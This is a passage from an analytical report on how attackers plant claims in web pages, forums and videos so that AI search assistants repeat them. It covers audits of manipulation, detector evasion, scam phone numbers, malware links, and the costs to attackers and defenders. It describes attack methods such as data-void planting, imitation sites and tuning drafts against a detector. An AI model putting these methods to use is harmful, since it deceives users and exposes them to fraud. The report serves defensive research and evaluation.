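Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that manual editing, or text written with the detector in mind, could weaken C-GEO Guard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which examines defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, concludes more generally that a defence that stops fixed attacks may still fail against stronger, adaptive ones.

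This affects the good results more than the bad ones. The figures of 29.2% for C-GEO Guard and 6.20% for GEO Defender may be lower than a provider would see once manipulators had learned how each defence worked. There is no reason to expect a general safety filter that misses ordinary planted text to do better against text written to evade it.

How quickly attackers could learn to evade a detector depends partly on whether they can test drafts against it in private. Zheng and colleagues offer C-GEO Guard for download to people who agree to use it for defensive research, which lets others check their results. But anyone with a copy could also score a draft before publishing it, much as Jin and colleagues' method revised product reviews by checking how a model ranked them. If a provider kept its detector secret, attackers would have to publish a page, wait for the search engine to pick it up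 and judge from the assistant's answers whether it had worked. Independent researchers would have no faster way to test the provider's claims.

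## What measurements and incident reports show about live products

Outsiders can still measure a live product by asking it many questions and checking which pages it cites, even if they don't know how its defences work. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the result most favourable to the providers. The study, which is separate from Chen and Ren's test of 13 models, found that AI search products blocked 99.78% of attacks that relied on traditional search spam.

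### A thousand spam pages

Chen and colleagues entered 11,800 terms into Google. Some concerned illegal or prohibited content, and the rest were trending phrases. They searched the top 50 results for each term for pages that used one of five spam techniques: cloaking, link farms, keyword stuffing, redirects planted on reputable sites, and illicit promotions hidden in copied legitimate text. They kept 200 pages for each technique, then entered the term that had led to each page three times into each of nine AI products, making 27,000 requests.

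The nine were ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source systems. The researchers left out Google's AI Overviews because its availability was limited and unstable, so the study provides no direct evidence about the product in which Google repeated the hot-dog article.

On average, the products did not search at all for 15.7% of the terms. When they searched, the spam page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When it did appear there, the answer left it out of the citations 85.2% of the time. Together these rates give:

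1 − (1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.9978

Multiplying each product's own rates shows that Komo cited the spam page in about 1.6% of requests, Perplexity in 0.6%, Gemini in under 0.2% and ChatGPT in none.

This is good evidence that old spam techniques work poorly on AI search, but weaker evidence that the products recognise spam. A page counted as a success on Google if it appeared in the top 50 results, but many AI products read fewer pages than that. STORM, one of the nine, retrieved about 28 pages per question when Zhang and colleagues tested it. A spam page in 40th place could therefore count as blocked by a product with no spam filter. To separate the effect of filtering from that of reading fewer pages, one would need to know how many legitimate pages in the same positions the products also left out.

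The products' rewording of queries also explains part of the result. When Chen and colleagues ran the rewritten queries on Google, 98.16% did not return the spam page that Google had listed for the original term. Spam built around one exact phrase drops out of the results when the phrase changes. Rewording affects popular forum threads less, since the Cornell team found that the same threads came back for many wordings of a question.

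ChatGPT had a perfect record largely because it ran no search for 75.8% of the terms. In 30.6% of those cases it refused on safety grounds, and in the other 69.4% it mistook the term for a statement instead of a search. It therefore avoided the spam page in about half of all requests (0.758 × 0.694 ≈ 53%) because it misunderstood what the user wanted. Someone who typed a full question would get less protection of this kind. The researchers' classifier also judged that 2% of the links ChatGPT cited in its answers on prohibited subjects led to illicit sites, though none was the particular page they were looking for.

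The models were also old, GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 for Gemini. Newer models might handle spam better, but they also search more often, which would remove some of ChatGPT's accidental protection.

Google's spam policy names most of the five techniques, and the page from Finch's uses none of them. The study therefore supports the providers' case on the techniques their rules cover most specifically, but it does not show how they handle a plain page that contains a false sentence.

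### Pages written for the language model

The same study includes a second experiment, on manipulation aimed at the language model. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such manipulation succeeds on live products where traditional spam fails, but the experiment's results don't support a conclusion that strong.

For that experiment, Chen and colleagues put 450 small websites online, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. They tested seven new techniques on 50 sites each, including shorter paragraphs, question-and-answer formatting and text that anticipated how an AI product would rewrite a user's query. Another 50 sites were unaltered, and the last 50 used the older trick of hiding a promotion in legitimate text. The researchers then asked the AI products for recommendations and told them to look only at the experiment's domain.

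The test sites competed only with one another, whereas the spam pages in the first experiment competed with the whole web. The two experiments therefore can't show that one kind of manipulation gets past retrieval more easily than the other. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open any of the test sites, so the second experiment has no results for the two largest products in it.

For the remaining products, the study reports each technique's share of all successes, not its success rate. With nine groups of 50 sites, equal shares would be about 11% each. On Perplexity, sites with shorter paragraphs made up 28% of the test sites retrieved, sites written to anticipate the rewritten queries made up 20%, and unaltered sites made up 7%. These shares can be compared fairly because the groups were the same size, but a technique with four times the share of unaltered sites may still succeed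 rarely.

Some of these shares come from small samples. All of Perplexity's citation-stage shares are multiples of 12.5%, so they may rest on as few as eight citations. The pattern also varied between products. Perplexica, one of the open-source systems, retrieved unaltered sites more than twice as often as sites that anticipated the rewritten queries. An honest shop can shorten its paragraphs too, so the experiment is better evidence of which formats these systems favour than of how well they resist lies.

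### An audit that began with harmful sites

Another audit found much worse results for the providers. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) took about 24,000 addresses from three public lists of malicious websites, with most entries dating from late 2024. They removed dead links, checked the rest by hand, and randomly picked 100 of the 325 harmful sites that remained. The harm ranged from phishing (fake sites that steal passwords or money) and malware to piracy and gambling.

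The researchers used GPT-4o to extract five keywords from each site's title, headings and description. They entered the keywords into seven products, first as they were and then rewritten as an ordinary question. They counted a harmful site as cited with a warning if the answer either warned the user or identified the official site.

| Product | Keywords, no warning | Keywords, warning | Question, no warning | Question, warning |
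|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| Copilot | 14% | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| Doubao | 10% | 21% | 18% | 5% |
| Perplexity Pro | 26% | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| Kimi | 32% | 4% | 40% | 6% |
| TextCortex | 34% | 6% | 29% | 2% |
| Grok | 41% | 7% | 44% | 4% |

Averaged over the seven products, 34% of answers to keywords and 30% of answers to questions cited a harmful site. Asking a question instead of entering keywords helped ChatGPT users, but users of Grok, Doubao and Kimi received more links to harmful sites without a warning that way. Luo and colleagues suspect that Doubao and Kimi, both Chinese products, have weaker safeguards for English questions that only imply a sensitive subject.

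ChatGPT and Perplexity appear in both audits. In the first, ChatGPT cited the spam page in 0% of requests and Perplexity in 0.6%. In the second, ChatGPT cited a harmful site in 21% of keyword searches and Perplexity in 35%. Chen and colleagues checked for one particular page in the first audit, while Luo and colleagues counted any harmful site in the answer in the second. Keywords taken from a harmful page also match it unusually well. ChatGPT Search nearly always had pages to choose from in the second audit, about 15 per query, whereas ChatGPT often didn't search in the first.

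Luo and colleagues also tested two invented subjects on Perplexity. For the first, they published a website and technical documentation for a fictitious trading platform. The documentation contained code that would have sent a user's private access key to the platform's owner. Perplexity lets users choose among several models, and all eight they tested reproduced the code without a warning.

For the second test, they published an "official" website about a fictional subject and, about three weeks later, an imitation that contradicted some of the original's facts and called it untrustworthy. All eight models treated the imitation as the authentic site and warned users about the original. Six used only the imitation's content. Both tests used data voids that the researchers created, so the results don't show that an imitation could displace a well-known bank. But Perplexity found these pages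 on the live web by itself, which makes the tests more realistic than most of the laboratory experiments.

### Forum pages in commercial research agents

Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from user-generated content. On the same questions, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI Deep Research drew only 0.4% from such content, or three of 748 citations.

In each of the 11 topic groups, Gemini cited at least one forum page or video in answer to two or more questions. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times. An outsider who could add text to one of these pages would have a fair chance of reaching Gemini's users, though how often Gemini would repeat the text is unknown.

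OpenAI's low figure may mean that its agent rarely reads forums, which would leave the Cornell attack few ways to reach it, or that the agent reads them but cites other sources. In the second case, a forum claim could still influence an answer without its source being cited. Zhang and colleagues also point to research by Mochizuki and others, in which 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to change.

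| Measurement | What the researchers counted | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers citing one particular spam page | Search terms that had led to that page on Google | About 0.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Answers citing any harmful site | Keywords taken from known harmful sites | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemini | Citations of user-generated content | All citations in 176 reports | 12.1% |
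| Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI | Citations of user-generated content | All citations in 176 reports | 0.4% |

A higher percentage here doesn't necessarily mean a greater danger to users. Most of the forum posts behind Gemini's 12.1% are presumably honest, and the 34% comes from searches chosen because a harmful site existed. If one ordinary search in a thousand resembled those in Luo's audit, and 34% of those went wrong, about one search in 3,000 would cite a harmful site. If one in 20 did, the figure would be one in 59. The audit doesn't show which estimate is closer, because nobody has measured how often real users ask such questions.

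### Before and after the changes of 2026

Both audits used material collected before Google changed its policy in May 2026, so neither can show whether the new wording or the later spam updates helped. Lily Ray's before-and-after comparison found that AI Overviews cited self-ranking lists 38% less often, which is consistent with Google having quietly begun to act against such lists.

A fall in citations has several possible causes, however. Google may have demoted the lists, changed how many sources an AI Overview cites, or changed which searches receive one. Outsiders can't tell which, because Google doesn't disclose what its spam updates target. Even if Google caused the whole fall deliberately, 62% of the earlier citations remained. A company's claim may also stay in the answer after the link to its list is gone.

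Ray is a search consultant, so she has a commercial interest in this subject. Companies that fear losing their place in AI answers are likely to pay for advice, whether they hear that a tactic works or that Google has begun to punish it. Her work also gives her access to many websites' search data and a practical reason to notice changes early. Her figures are useful, but someone who doesn't sell search advice needs to confirm them.

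The same caution applies to marketing firms' claims about which sources AI systems use. Zhang and colleagues rely on Profound's analysis of over 4 billion citations for the claim that Reddit is the most cited site across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity. Profound sells AI-visibility tools to brands, and a brand that believes Reddit determines what chatbots recommend is a likely customer. The Cornell team's own counts support part of the claim, since Reddit supplied 58% of the user-generated content that Gemini cited.

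### False phone numbers and download links

Unlike the audits, incident reports provide evidence of people using source poisoning for fraud. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Vigilance Security described a campaign they called Dark Sourcery. The attackers publish false customer-service numbers, email addresses and login pages in the names of real companies so that AI assistants will pass them on to people who ask for help.

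Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that researchers detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appear every day on social networks and on government and university websites. Someone who asks about cancelling a flight may be given the attackers' phone number and reach a call centre that charges far more than the airline would.

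The choice of websites probably helps the attackers. In the spam study, ChatGPT's share of links to high-ranking sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's, and Chen and colleagues warned that trust in such sites could let in comments and redirects planted on them. Repetition across different sites may help too. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, Ariel Simon, the firm's vice-president of research, told the security publication Dark Reading that the attackers combined institutional sites with forums, social networks and reviews. This agrees with the laboratory finding that several apparently independent sources sway a model's answer more often than one does.

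The campaign also matters because airlines and banks publish their real numbers on their own websites, so they are not data voids. If assistants give out the false numbers, planted text can compete with an official source, at least for some narrowly worded questions.

The researchers found tens of thousands of pages carrying false contacts and similar material. *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a report in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, says that when the researchers called some of the phone numbers, the people who answered offered help with a booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to payment-card details. The researchers did not know the full size of the campaign or how many people had fallen for it.

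The figure of 374 counts the brands that attackers targeted, not the brands whose false contacts appeared in AI answers. IlSoftware.it notes that it comes from the security firm itself and not from an independent census. The firm has an interest in drawing attention to a threat that it built a system to detect. The calls are stronger evidence because they showed that real people were waiting to answer.

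The planted pages are hard to remove. Globes reports that archived copies still supply the false numbers after the original posts are gone. The researchers say that companies whose names the attackers used mostly replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem was not theirs to fix.

Google and OpenAI also rejected the researchers' reports. Google said that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who report security flaws. That decision may be weak evidence of what Google's spam team does, since the team could still address a case that falls outside the program. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary.

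OpenAI raises a real difficulty, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a report. If ChatGPT gave a false number in one answer out of 20, an employee who asked the question three times would have an 86% chance of seeing no false number (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), while thousands of customers asking the same question would receive hundreds of them. When answers vary, it is more useful to ask the question many times and calculate how often the answer is false.

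Other reports describe similar frauds. *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, says that the Washington Post and Digital Trends both found AI Overviews showing phone numbers that did not belong to the companies named. Fraudsters had placed the numbers on fake pages and in comment sections. Since 1 August 2026, Swedish telephone operators have had to block scam calls made from hijacked numbers, but this does not protect people who call a fraudster's number they found in an AI answer.

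Microsoft has reported a campaign that used false download links to spread malware. According to Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* (2026), the attackers imitated popular utilities such as HWMonitor and used over 150 web domains from March 2026. Their software secretly mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers and gave the attackers remote access. Most of the campaign relied on manipulated search results, but in April Microsoft found cases where chatbots had supplied the links.

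Microsoft has only indirect evidence that chatbots played a part. Chatbot conversations appeared as a possible origin in traffic data linked to the malicious domains, and the company says it based its conclusion on observed patterns and correlated data. Help Net Security does not say how many such cases there were or name the chatbots. Judging from the report, the method probably reached some users, but there is no way to tell from it whether chatbots are safer or more dangerous than an ordinary search for the same software.

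Luo and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT. The code directed him to a fake service for the cryptocurrency Solana, where he entered his private key, and thieves emptied his account within 30 minutes. The source is a social media thread, which doesn't establish whether ChatGPT found the fake service by searching or had learned of it in training.

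### The work left to volunteers

People who are not paid by AI providers do much of the work of removing planted claims from Reddit and Wikipedia. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported a complaint from the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and other attempts to improve the body, that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims.

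Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) says that the moderators now allow both subjects only in weekly threads, not in separate posts. Volunteers can watch one thread more easily than dozens of posts, but honest members can no longer start their own discussions on them. The rule also applies only to this forum, so a seller can move to another one with less watchful moderators.

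Zhang and colleagues write that several online communities changed their moderation after a draft of the Cornell paper became public. The moderators of r/biohackers attributed their ban to the sellers' posts, so it is better evidence of a problem they were already seeing than of the paper's influence. They saw attempted manipulation but did not measure how many of the posts reached a chatbot or how many answers changed as a result.

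Wikipedia's editors also face large amounts of promotional text, according to 404 Media. They often remove obvious advertising quickly, but less noticeable fabrications can last. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, which stayed up for over a decade before they were exposed in 2022. Stoner's card-game title stayed in the English edition for more than a year.

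Moderation quality also varies between forums. The Cornell team cites research by Corsi and others, which found that Reddit communities with well-established rules did much more to correct misinformation, while others repeatedly upvoted unreliable material. An AI system that treats all of Reddit as equally reliable would miss this difference. A provider could give more weight to forums with active moderators, but it would then depend even more on their unpaid work.

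### Why incident reports give no rate

Technology sites repeated the original r/biohackers report, and the case then entered a public database as OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026). The entry has an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. All these accounts go back to the same moderators, so counting them separately would count one complaint several times.

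Even a list without duplicates would not give a rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = false answers × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

Only the first measures manipulation. The other two are probably small and can change quickly. A person who calls a false airline number may believe the airline overcharged them. A person whose computer mines cryptocurrency for a stranger may never find out, or may not remember that the download link came from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer is usually private and may differ the next time someone asks.

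Suppose manipulators cause 10,000 false answers in one year, and people notice and report 1% of them, or 100. If the number of false answers doubles the next year but the share reported falls to 0.4%, there will be 80 reports. A provider could then truthfully announce a 20% fall in reported incidents even though false answers had doubled.

The share can fall because manipulators become subtler, newspapers lose interest in a familiar story, or people stop reporting after a provider closes their case. It can also rise without any change in manipulation if someone starts looking more closely. Vigilance Security found attacks on 374 brands with a detection system it had built to find them, and some of those attacks may have been running for months before anyone looked.

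## Whether the costs favour attackers or defenders

Incident reports cannot show how common source poisoning is, but simple arithmetic can show when it is profitable. An attack is profitable as long as the answers it changes are worth more to the attacker than the cost of planting the claim and replanting it after each removal. Providers keep pace if their fixes make most attacks cost more than they earn, even if some planted claims get through. A provider can therefore keep pace on one subject and fall behind on another, because an answer that names the wrong barometer repairer is worth far less to a manipulator than one that gives a false airline phone number.

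### The cost of one swayed answer

Suppose someone buys a $12 web domain and plants a claim on it. Users ask 20 relevant questions a day, 30% of all the answers repeat the claim, and the page stays online for 60 days. Leaving labour aside, each swayed answer costs:

$12 ÷ (20 × 0.30 × 60) = $12 ÷ 360 ≈ $0.03

All these numbers are assumptions, but they show how much different fixes would achieve.

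| Case | Answers swayed | Cost per swayed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 360 | 3 cents |
| Success rate halved to 15% | 180 | 7 cents |
| Page removed after two days | 12 | $1 |
| Both changes | 6 | $2 |

Advertising prices give a rough idea of what an answer is worth to a seller. According to Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search*, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and charged $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents a view. Swaying an answer for 3 cents would cost half as much as an ad view. At $1, it would cost about 17 times as much, and most sellers would do better to buy the ad, although a recommendation in the answer is probably worth more than an ad view.

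Removing a page after two days is so effective because it cuts the page's time online to a thirtieth. To reach $1 by making the model more sceptical, a provider would have to cut the success rate from 30% to 1%. The best detector of planted claims in the experiments only about halved the success rate.

Google's spam updates are too infrequent to remove planted pages this quickly on their own. Rijo notes that the interval between them had shrunk to 37 days by September. If every update caught all planted pages and nothing caught them sooner, a page planted at a random moment would last about 18 days on average, and each swayed answer would cost about 11 cents. In practice, some pages will disappear sooner because Google's systems also work between updates, and others may survive several updates.

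Fast removal has less effect when planting is cheaper. With removal after two days, a $2 domain cuts the cost per swayed answer from $1 to 17 cents. A forum comment needs no domain, so it costs only the writer's time, which is $1 for two minutes at $30 an hour. If the comment sways answers at the same rate and moderators delete it after two days, each swayed answer costs about 8 cents, and the writer can post another comment.

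Moderators can still limit manipulation if they delete planted comments early enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that a comment deleted before a search engine indexes it may sway no answers, because search indexes lag behind the live web. They also expect that an attacker may have to repost repeatedly in a heavily moderated forum. Reddit told 404 Media that it will ask suspicious accounts that appear automated to prove that a human runs them, which should make reposting in bulk more expensive.

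Fraud is much harder to make unprofitable. Suppose one in a hundred people who receive a false airline phone number calls it and loses $300. Each swayed answer is then worth an average of $3 to the fraudster, and four of them cover the cost of a $12 domain. Under the starting assumptions that takes 16 hours, so removal after two days would be too slow.

Fast removal also gives people a way to suppress honest pages. In 2025 someone repeatedly used a Google removal tool to hide an article by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that defends journalists. The person reported a misspelt version of the article's address. Google's crawler found no page there, so Google dropped the real article from its results. Whenever the article returned, the person sent another request, nine of them between 7 May and 23 June. If Google removed pages within hours of a complaint, the owner of Finch's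 could use the same method against an honest competitor. Checking complaints first would prevent this, but planted pages would stay up during the checks.

### The critics' argument

Critics first point to how little effort an attack takes. Germain and Stoner each spent about 20 minutes on their attacks, and Triedman of the Cornell team told 404 Media that the way to attack these systems is "usually so much dumber than you think it is". Search consultant Lily Ray says chatbots are very easy to trick and AI companies are moving faster than they can control accuracy, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB.

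Attackers are also unlikely to run out of data voids. Golebiewski and boyd showed that news events and obscure names create new ones, and AI search seems to have exposed another kind. Ray writes in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that questions about the best brand for a given purpose used to have little competition, because most companies were embarrassed to show human readers pages biased towards their own products. That changed when companies learned that these pages influenced AI answers. Ray found 184 pages on which a software company ranked its own product, usually first, and the number of such pages grew sharply in 2025.

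That growth complicates the critics' case a little. Once twenty companies have each declared themselves the best, they have filled the gap in content, and each page is less likely to determine the answer. This competition reduces what any one manipulator gains, but it doesn't make the answer more trustworthy, because the answer may still favour a company that planted its own claim.

Another argument is that a penalty applies to only one site, so the people behind it can move to another. In *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*, published by Search Engine Journal, the Telegraph's director of search optimisation, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, describes networks of blogs that secretly belong to one owner and link to the site that earns the money. The owner uses a different hosting company and internet address for each blog so that Google can't connect them, and starts a new blog when Google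 penalises one.

The Cornell researchers add that a planted claim need not look like spam. Zhang and colleagues expect that any trained detector would always lag behind attackers' changing methods, and nobody has yet collected the labelled examples of planted and honest forum posts needed to train one. Southern (2026) uses their paper in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* to explain why Google will struggle to enforce its new wording at the source.

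Other critics worry mainly about the harm false answers could do. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in UNB's report that people could abuse AI systems for scams. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search consultancy, fears that users will follow medical advice that makes them sicker or legal advice that leads them to break the law. These warnings bear on the cost argument because false answers often earn the most money on the subjects where they do the most harm. But they don't show that attacks on those subjects succeed as often as attacks on invented contests.

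### The providers' argument

A provider sees every question its users ask and every page its systems retrieve, while an attacker sees only a few answers. A provider that runs its own search engine can also change the ranking of millions of pages at once. John Mueller of Google thinks tricks fail because they become popular. In the interview that Schwartz reports, he says people find a trick and write about it, everyone copies it, and by then the systems can easily recognise it. He says a list of the best products isn't spam in itself, but a company that relies on thousands of them is taking a risk.

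The history of self-ranking lists supports him, though the response was slow. Ray reports that dozens of sites that used the tactic heavily began to lose search traffic around 20 January 2026. Many of the losses spread from the section with the lists to the whole domain. She analysed more than 40 of these sites. Most also used other dubious methods, such as mass-produced AI text, so the lists alone may not have caused the losses.

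AI answers took longer to change. In its *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, examined 232,000 citations about software from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11% went to companies' rankings of their own products, and that share did not fall during the 12 weeks. Ray then checked 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June. AI Overviews cited 323 self-promotional lists, but in 224 cases (69%) it did not recommend the company that wrote the list. Rijo reports that Ray's figure was 83% by October.

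If the October figure is comparable, the share of cases in which the company got its recommendation fell from 31% to 17%. A company that depended on its list would then pay almost twice as much for each recommendation. The lists may be responsible for even less than the 17%, because a well-known company would often have been recommended anyway. But Ray has no figures from before April, so her data can't show how well the tactic worked at its peak. The tactic may have been profitable for roughly a year, from its spread in 2025 to these results.

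Penalties should discourage established businesses, which have a reputation to lose, far more than fraudsters. Suppose a company earns $200,000 a year from visitors who find it through Google, and a penalty would cost it half of that. Even a 1% chance of a penalty adds $1,000 to the expected cost of a planted page. Someone using a $12 domain can lose only $12. The effect is uneven even among businesses. Ray writes in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* that many sites published more self-ranking lists despite the risk because the lists worked so well.

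Attackers can also buy an established domain for its reputation. Search Engine Journal describes someone who acquired the former domain of a London road-safety organisation and turned it into a page of betting sites. Clarkson-Bennett notes that such domains are expensive and become worthless after a penalty. This helps the providers, since an attacker who needs an old, respected domain has to earn back much more than $12.

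The providers' case is strongest on subjects that many people write about. The Cornell attack, for example, had almost no editable pages to target on weight-loss supplements. Ray found that the companies AI Overviews recommended were mostly those that many other sites already mentioned and linked to. An attacker would have to imitate all those mentions and links. The false airline numbers are a reason not to rely too much on this advantage.

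### The comparison with search spam

Mueller says that "none of this is new" and compares mass-produced AI text with keyword stuffing and white text on a white background. iPullRank's *The Vicious Cycle of SEO*, a summary of a talk by Ray, describes a similar history of repeated "gold rushes" in which search marketers share a trick until Google ends it with an update. Panda, Penguin and the large March 2024 update each ended methods that had been profitable.

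Search spam became less profitable but persisted. In January 2024, two months before that last update, Ray told Fortune (2024) that Google's results were the worst she had seen in her 14-year career and that the scammers seemed to be winning. Clarkson-Bennett wrote at the end of 2025 that Google had been getting spam under control a few years earlier but was now losing. Both practitioners were giving impressions and did not measure the rate of spam, but their accounts suggest that spam stays contained only while a search company keeps working at it.

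Clarkson-Bennett suspects that Google had shifted its effort away from fighting spam. He counted four updates in 2025, down from seven in 2024, and argued that AI answers cost far more to produce than a page of links and compete with spam-fighting for money. His argument is speculative because Google does not publish the cost of an AI search, and its four spam updates in 2026 suggest renewed attention to the problem. Cost still matters for defences that need extra model calls, such as screening every retrieved page.

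The comparison with search spam is weaker when AI gives a single written answer, because the reader doesn't see the competing pages that a list of links would show. According to Ticong, Ray told the BBC that AI is creating a "one true answer" world. An amount of spam that did little harm in a list of links could do more harm in a single answer.

AI answers also change who profits. Old search spam usually made money when people visited a site. Ray cites a 2025 Pew Research study in which users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits, so a spammer who lives on advertising earns less from an AI answer than from a link. But a company that wants its name recommended, or a fraudster who wants people to call a number, doesn't need clicks. Google's long experience with spam made for clicks may not apply well to these attackers.

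On the other hand, a written answer gives the provider a defence that a list of links lacks. Google can cite a self-ranking list as evidence of which products exist and ignore the author's praise of its own. In many of Ray's examples, the recommendation went to competitors named in the list. AI Overviews also showed her a warning that the field of search consultants was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". This defence works when the author's interest is obvious and there are other candidates to recommend, but in Port Allard there are none.

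### Paid mentions, forums and videos

When Google makes self-ranking lists less useful, marketers can move to channels that it treats differently. *AI Search Tactics That Will Bite You Later with Lily Ray*, an interview published by the marketing-software company BuzzStream, lists paid mentions among current tactics and suggests that a crackdown like Google's Penguin update may follow. Companies such as RedRover advertise Reddit placements as a way to change AI answers, according to 404 Media.

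The sources Google cites have also shifted. Ray reports that AI Overviews increasingly cite Reddit for questions containing the word "best", and that citations of Forbes Advisor have surged since March. Google may have replaced biased lists with sources it considers better, so the shift doesn't show that manipulation has moved to those sites. But it does make a mention on them more valuable, which gives manipulators a reason to target them.

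Pushing attackers to another channel can still be a partial success if the new channel costs more. Suppose a paid article costs $500 and sways answers at the same rate as the page in the example. Over 60 days, each swayed answer costs about $1.39, compared with 3 cents for the $12 domain. If the article stays up for a year, the cost falls to about 23 cents. An article on a respected site may also sway answers more often. Press releases are cheaper, and Google's site reputation policy does not stop attackers from using them.

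Video is the least explored of these channels. In the Cornell study, YouTube supplied 15% of the addresses that STORM retrieved for product comparisons. The agents read only the text around a video, such as its title, description and comments, so a manipulator could influence them without making a convincing video. Google's Gemini models can also process the video itself. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks through sound or pictures, so it is unknown how well filters built for text would work against such attacks.

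Marketers could also move from one provider to another. Ray's figures cover only Google. Makosiewicz, in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, cites an analysis of 750 ChatGPT prompts in which lists of the "best" products were the most common type of source. Many such lists are independent reviews, and in Peec AI's data only about 4% of ChatGPT's citations went to self-promotional ones. If ChatGPT is already more selective, marketers gain little by moving there from Google. But one page can serve several assistants at no extra cost, so it may stay profitable after one provider has blocked it.

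### True and false claims that read alike

Suppose another workshop in Port Allard really did win a regional craft prize in 2024 and says so on its website in the same words as Finch's. A filter that reads only the two pages must pass both or block both, however well its designers train it. Judging intent doesn't help, since both owners want an assistant to recommend them to customers.

Intent is also easy to hide. A moderator of r/biohackers told 404 Media about a thread in which a supposedly ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After others had replied, the member added a link to the app, saying people kept asking for it. The moderator believes the app's makers started the thread and used bots for some of the comments. A filter that checked the first post would have found only a health question.

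Filters can still raise manipulators' costs by forcing them to give up mass production, fake experts and other practices that make their pages recognisable, but filters cannot determine whether an obscure prize exists.

### What corroboration costs newcomers

A provider could require independent sources to support a claim before repeating it. How much this costs an attacker depends on how well the provider checks independence. If three separate websites are enough, the attacker can buy three domains for $36, and the cost per swayed answer in the example rises from 3 cents to 10 cents. The experiments suggest that the attack may also succeed more often, because models give more weight to claims that several sources appear to support. If the sites must have different owners and their own histories, the cost rises much further.

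Honest newcomers must meet the same requirement without faking anything. A repairer who has just opened a workshop must wait until real customers or a local newspaper write about it, while a liar can write three fake reviews in an afternoon. Ray's results suggest that software companies already face this problem. Little-known companies, some of which may have had better products, usually failed to get a recommendation from their own lists, while well-known ones could publish the same kind of list and still get one.

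Declining to answer when no corroboration exists protects users and leaves the attacker with nothing to gain. About one in five of Ray's software questions produced no AI Overview, though the reason is unknown. But an assistant that always declined in data voids would be useless for questions about many small towns, rare hobbies and new products. The small models in the experiments also withheld many correct answers when told to decline.

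A cheaper compromise is for the AI to repeat the claim but warn that only Finch's makes it. An honest newcomer could still appear in the answer with the same kind of warning. The attacker would keep some of the benefit, because a user with no alternative may call Finch's anyway, but the user would know where the claim came from.

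## What evidence would show that a fix works

Suppose Google announces that its AI answers no longer repeat awards that businesses have invented for themselves, and points out that Finch's no longer appears in the answer about Port Allard. To check this, an outsider has to test whether the same trick still works for another business in another town. That means planting new claims, testing them on a real product and comparing the results over time. The existing studies do not combine all three.

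### From an announcement to a test

The tester should first turn the provider's announcement into a prediction that could prove false. "We have strengthened our protections" is too vague to test, but it could become "When a business's own website is the only source for an award, AI Overviews will state the award as fact for fewer than 5% of such claims." This version can be tested because it names a product, a kind of page and a threshold. Before collecting any results, the tester should write down the prediction, the number of claims to test and the scoring rules, and leave a dated copy with someone neutral. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the fix look best or worst.

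Each claim needs a subject the provider has never seen, such as a sundial prize in a fictional village. It should not involve real people or companies, health, money or elections. An unusual invented name makes scoring easier, because an answer that contains it almost certainly drew on the planted page. The tester can check this by leaving ten of the claims unpublished and asking about them anyway. If the assistant confirms some of those prizes, it is guessing or going along with the question, and the results for the published claims are too high.

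The tester spreads the claims over many subjects, because a hundred claims about sundials would mostly test how the product handles sundials. The tester also uses several channels, such as business websites, press releases and video descriptions, and randomly chooses which claims go online before the fix and which after, so that neither set is easier to believe.

The measurement from before a fix is the hardest to get, because providers usually announce fixes only after making them, if at all. Testers could publish a small batch of new claims every month so that they have a baseline whenever a fix arrives.

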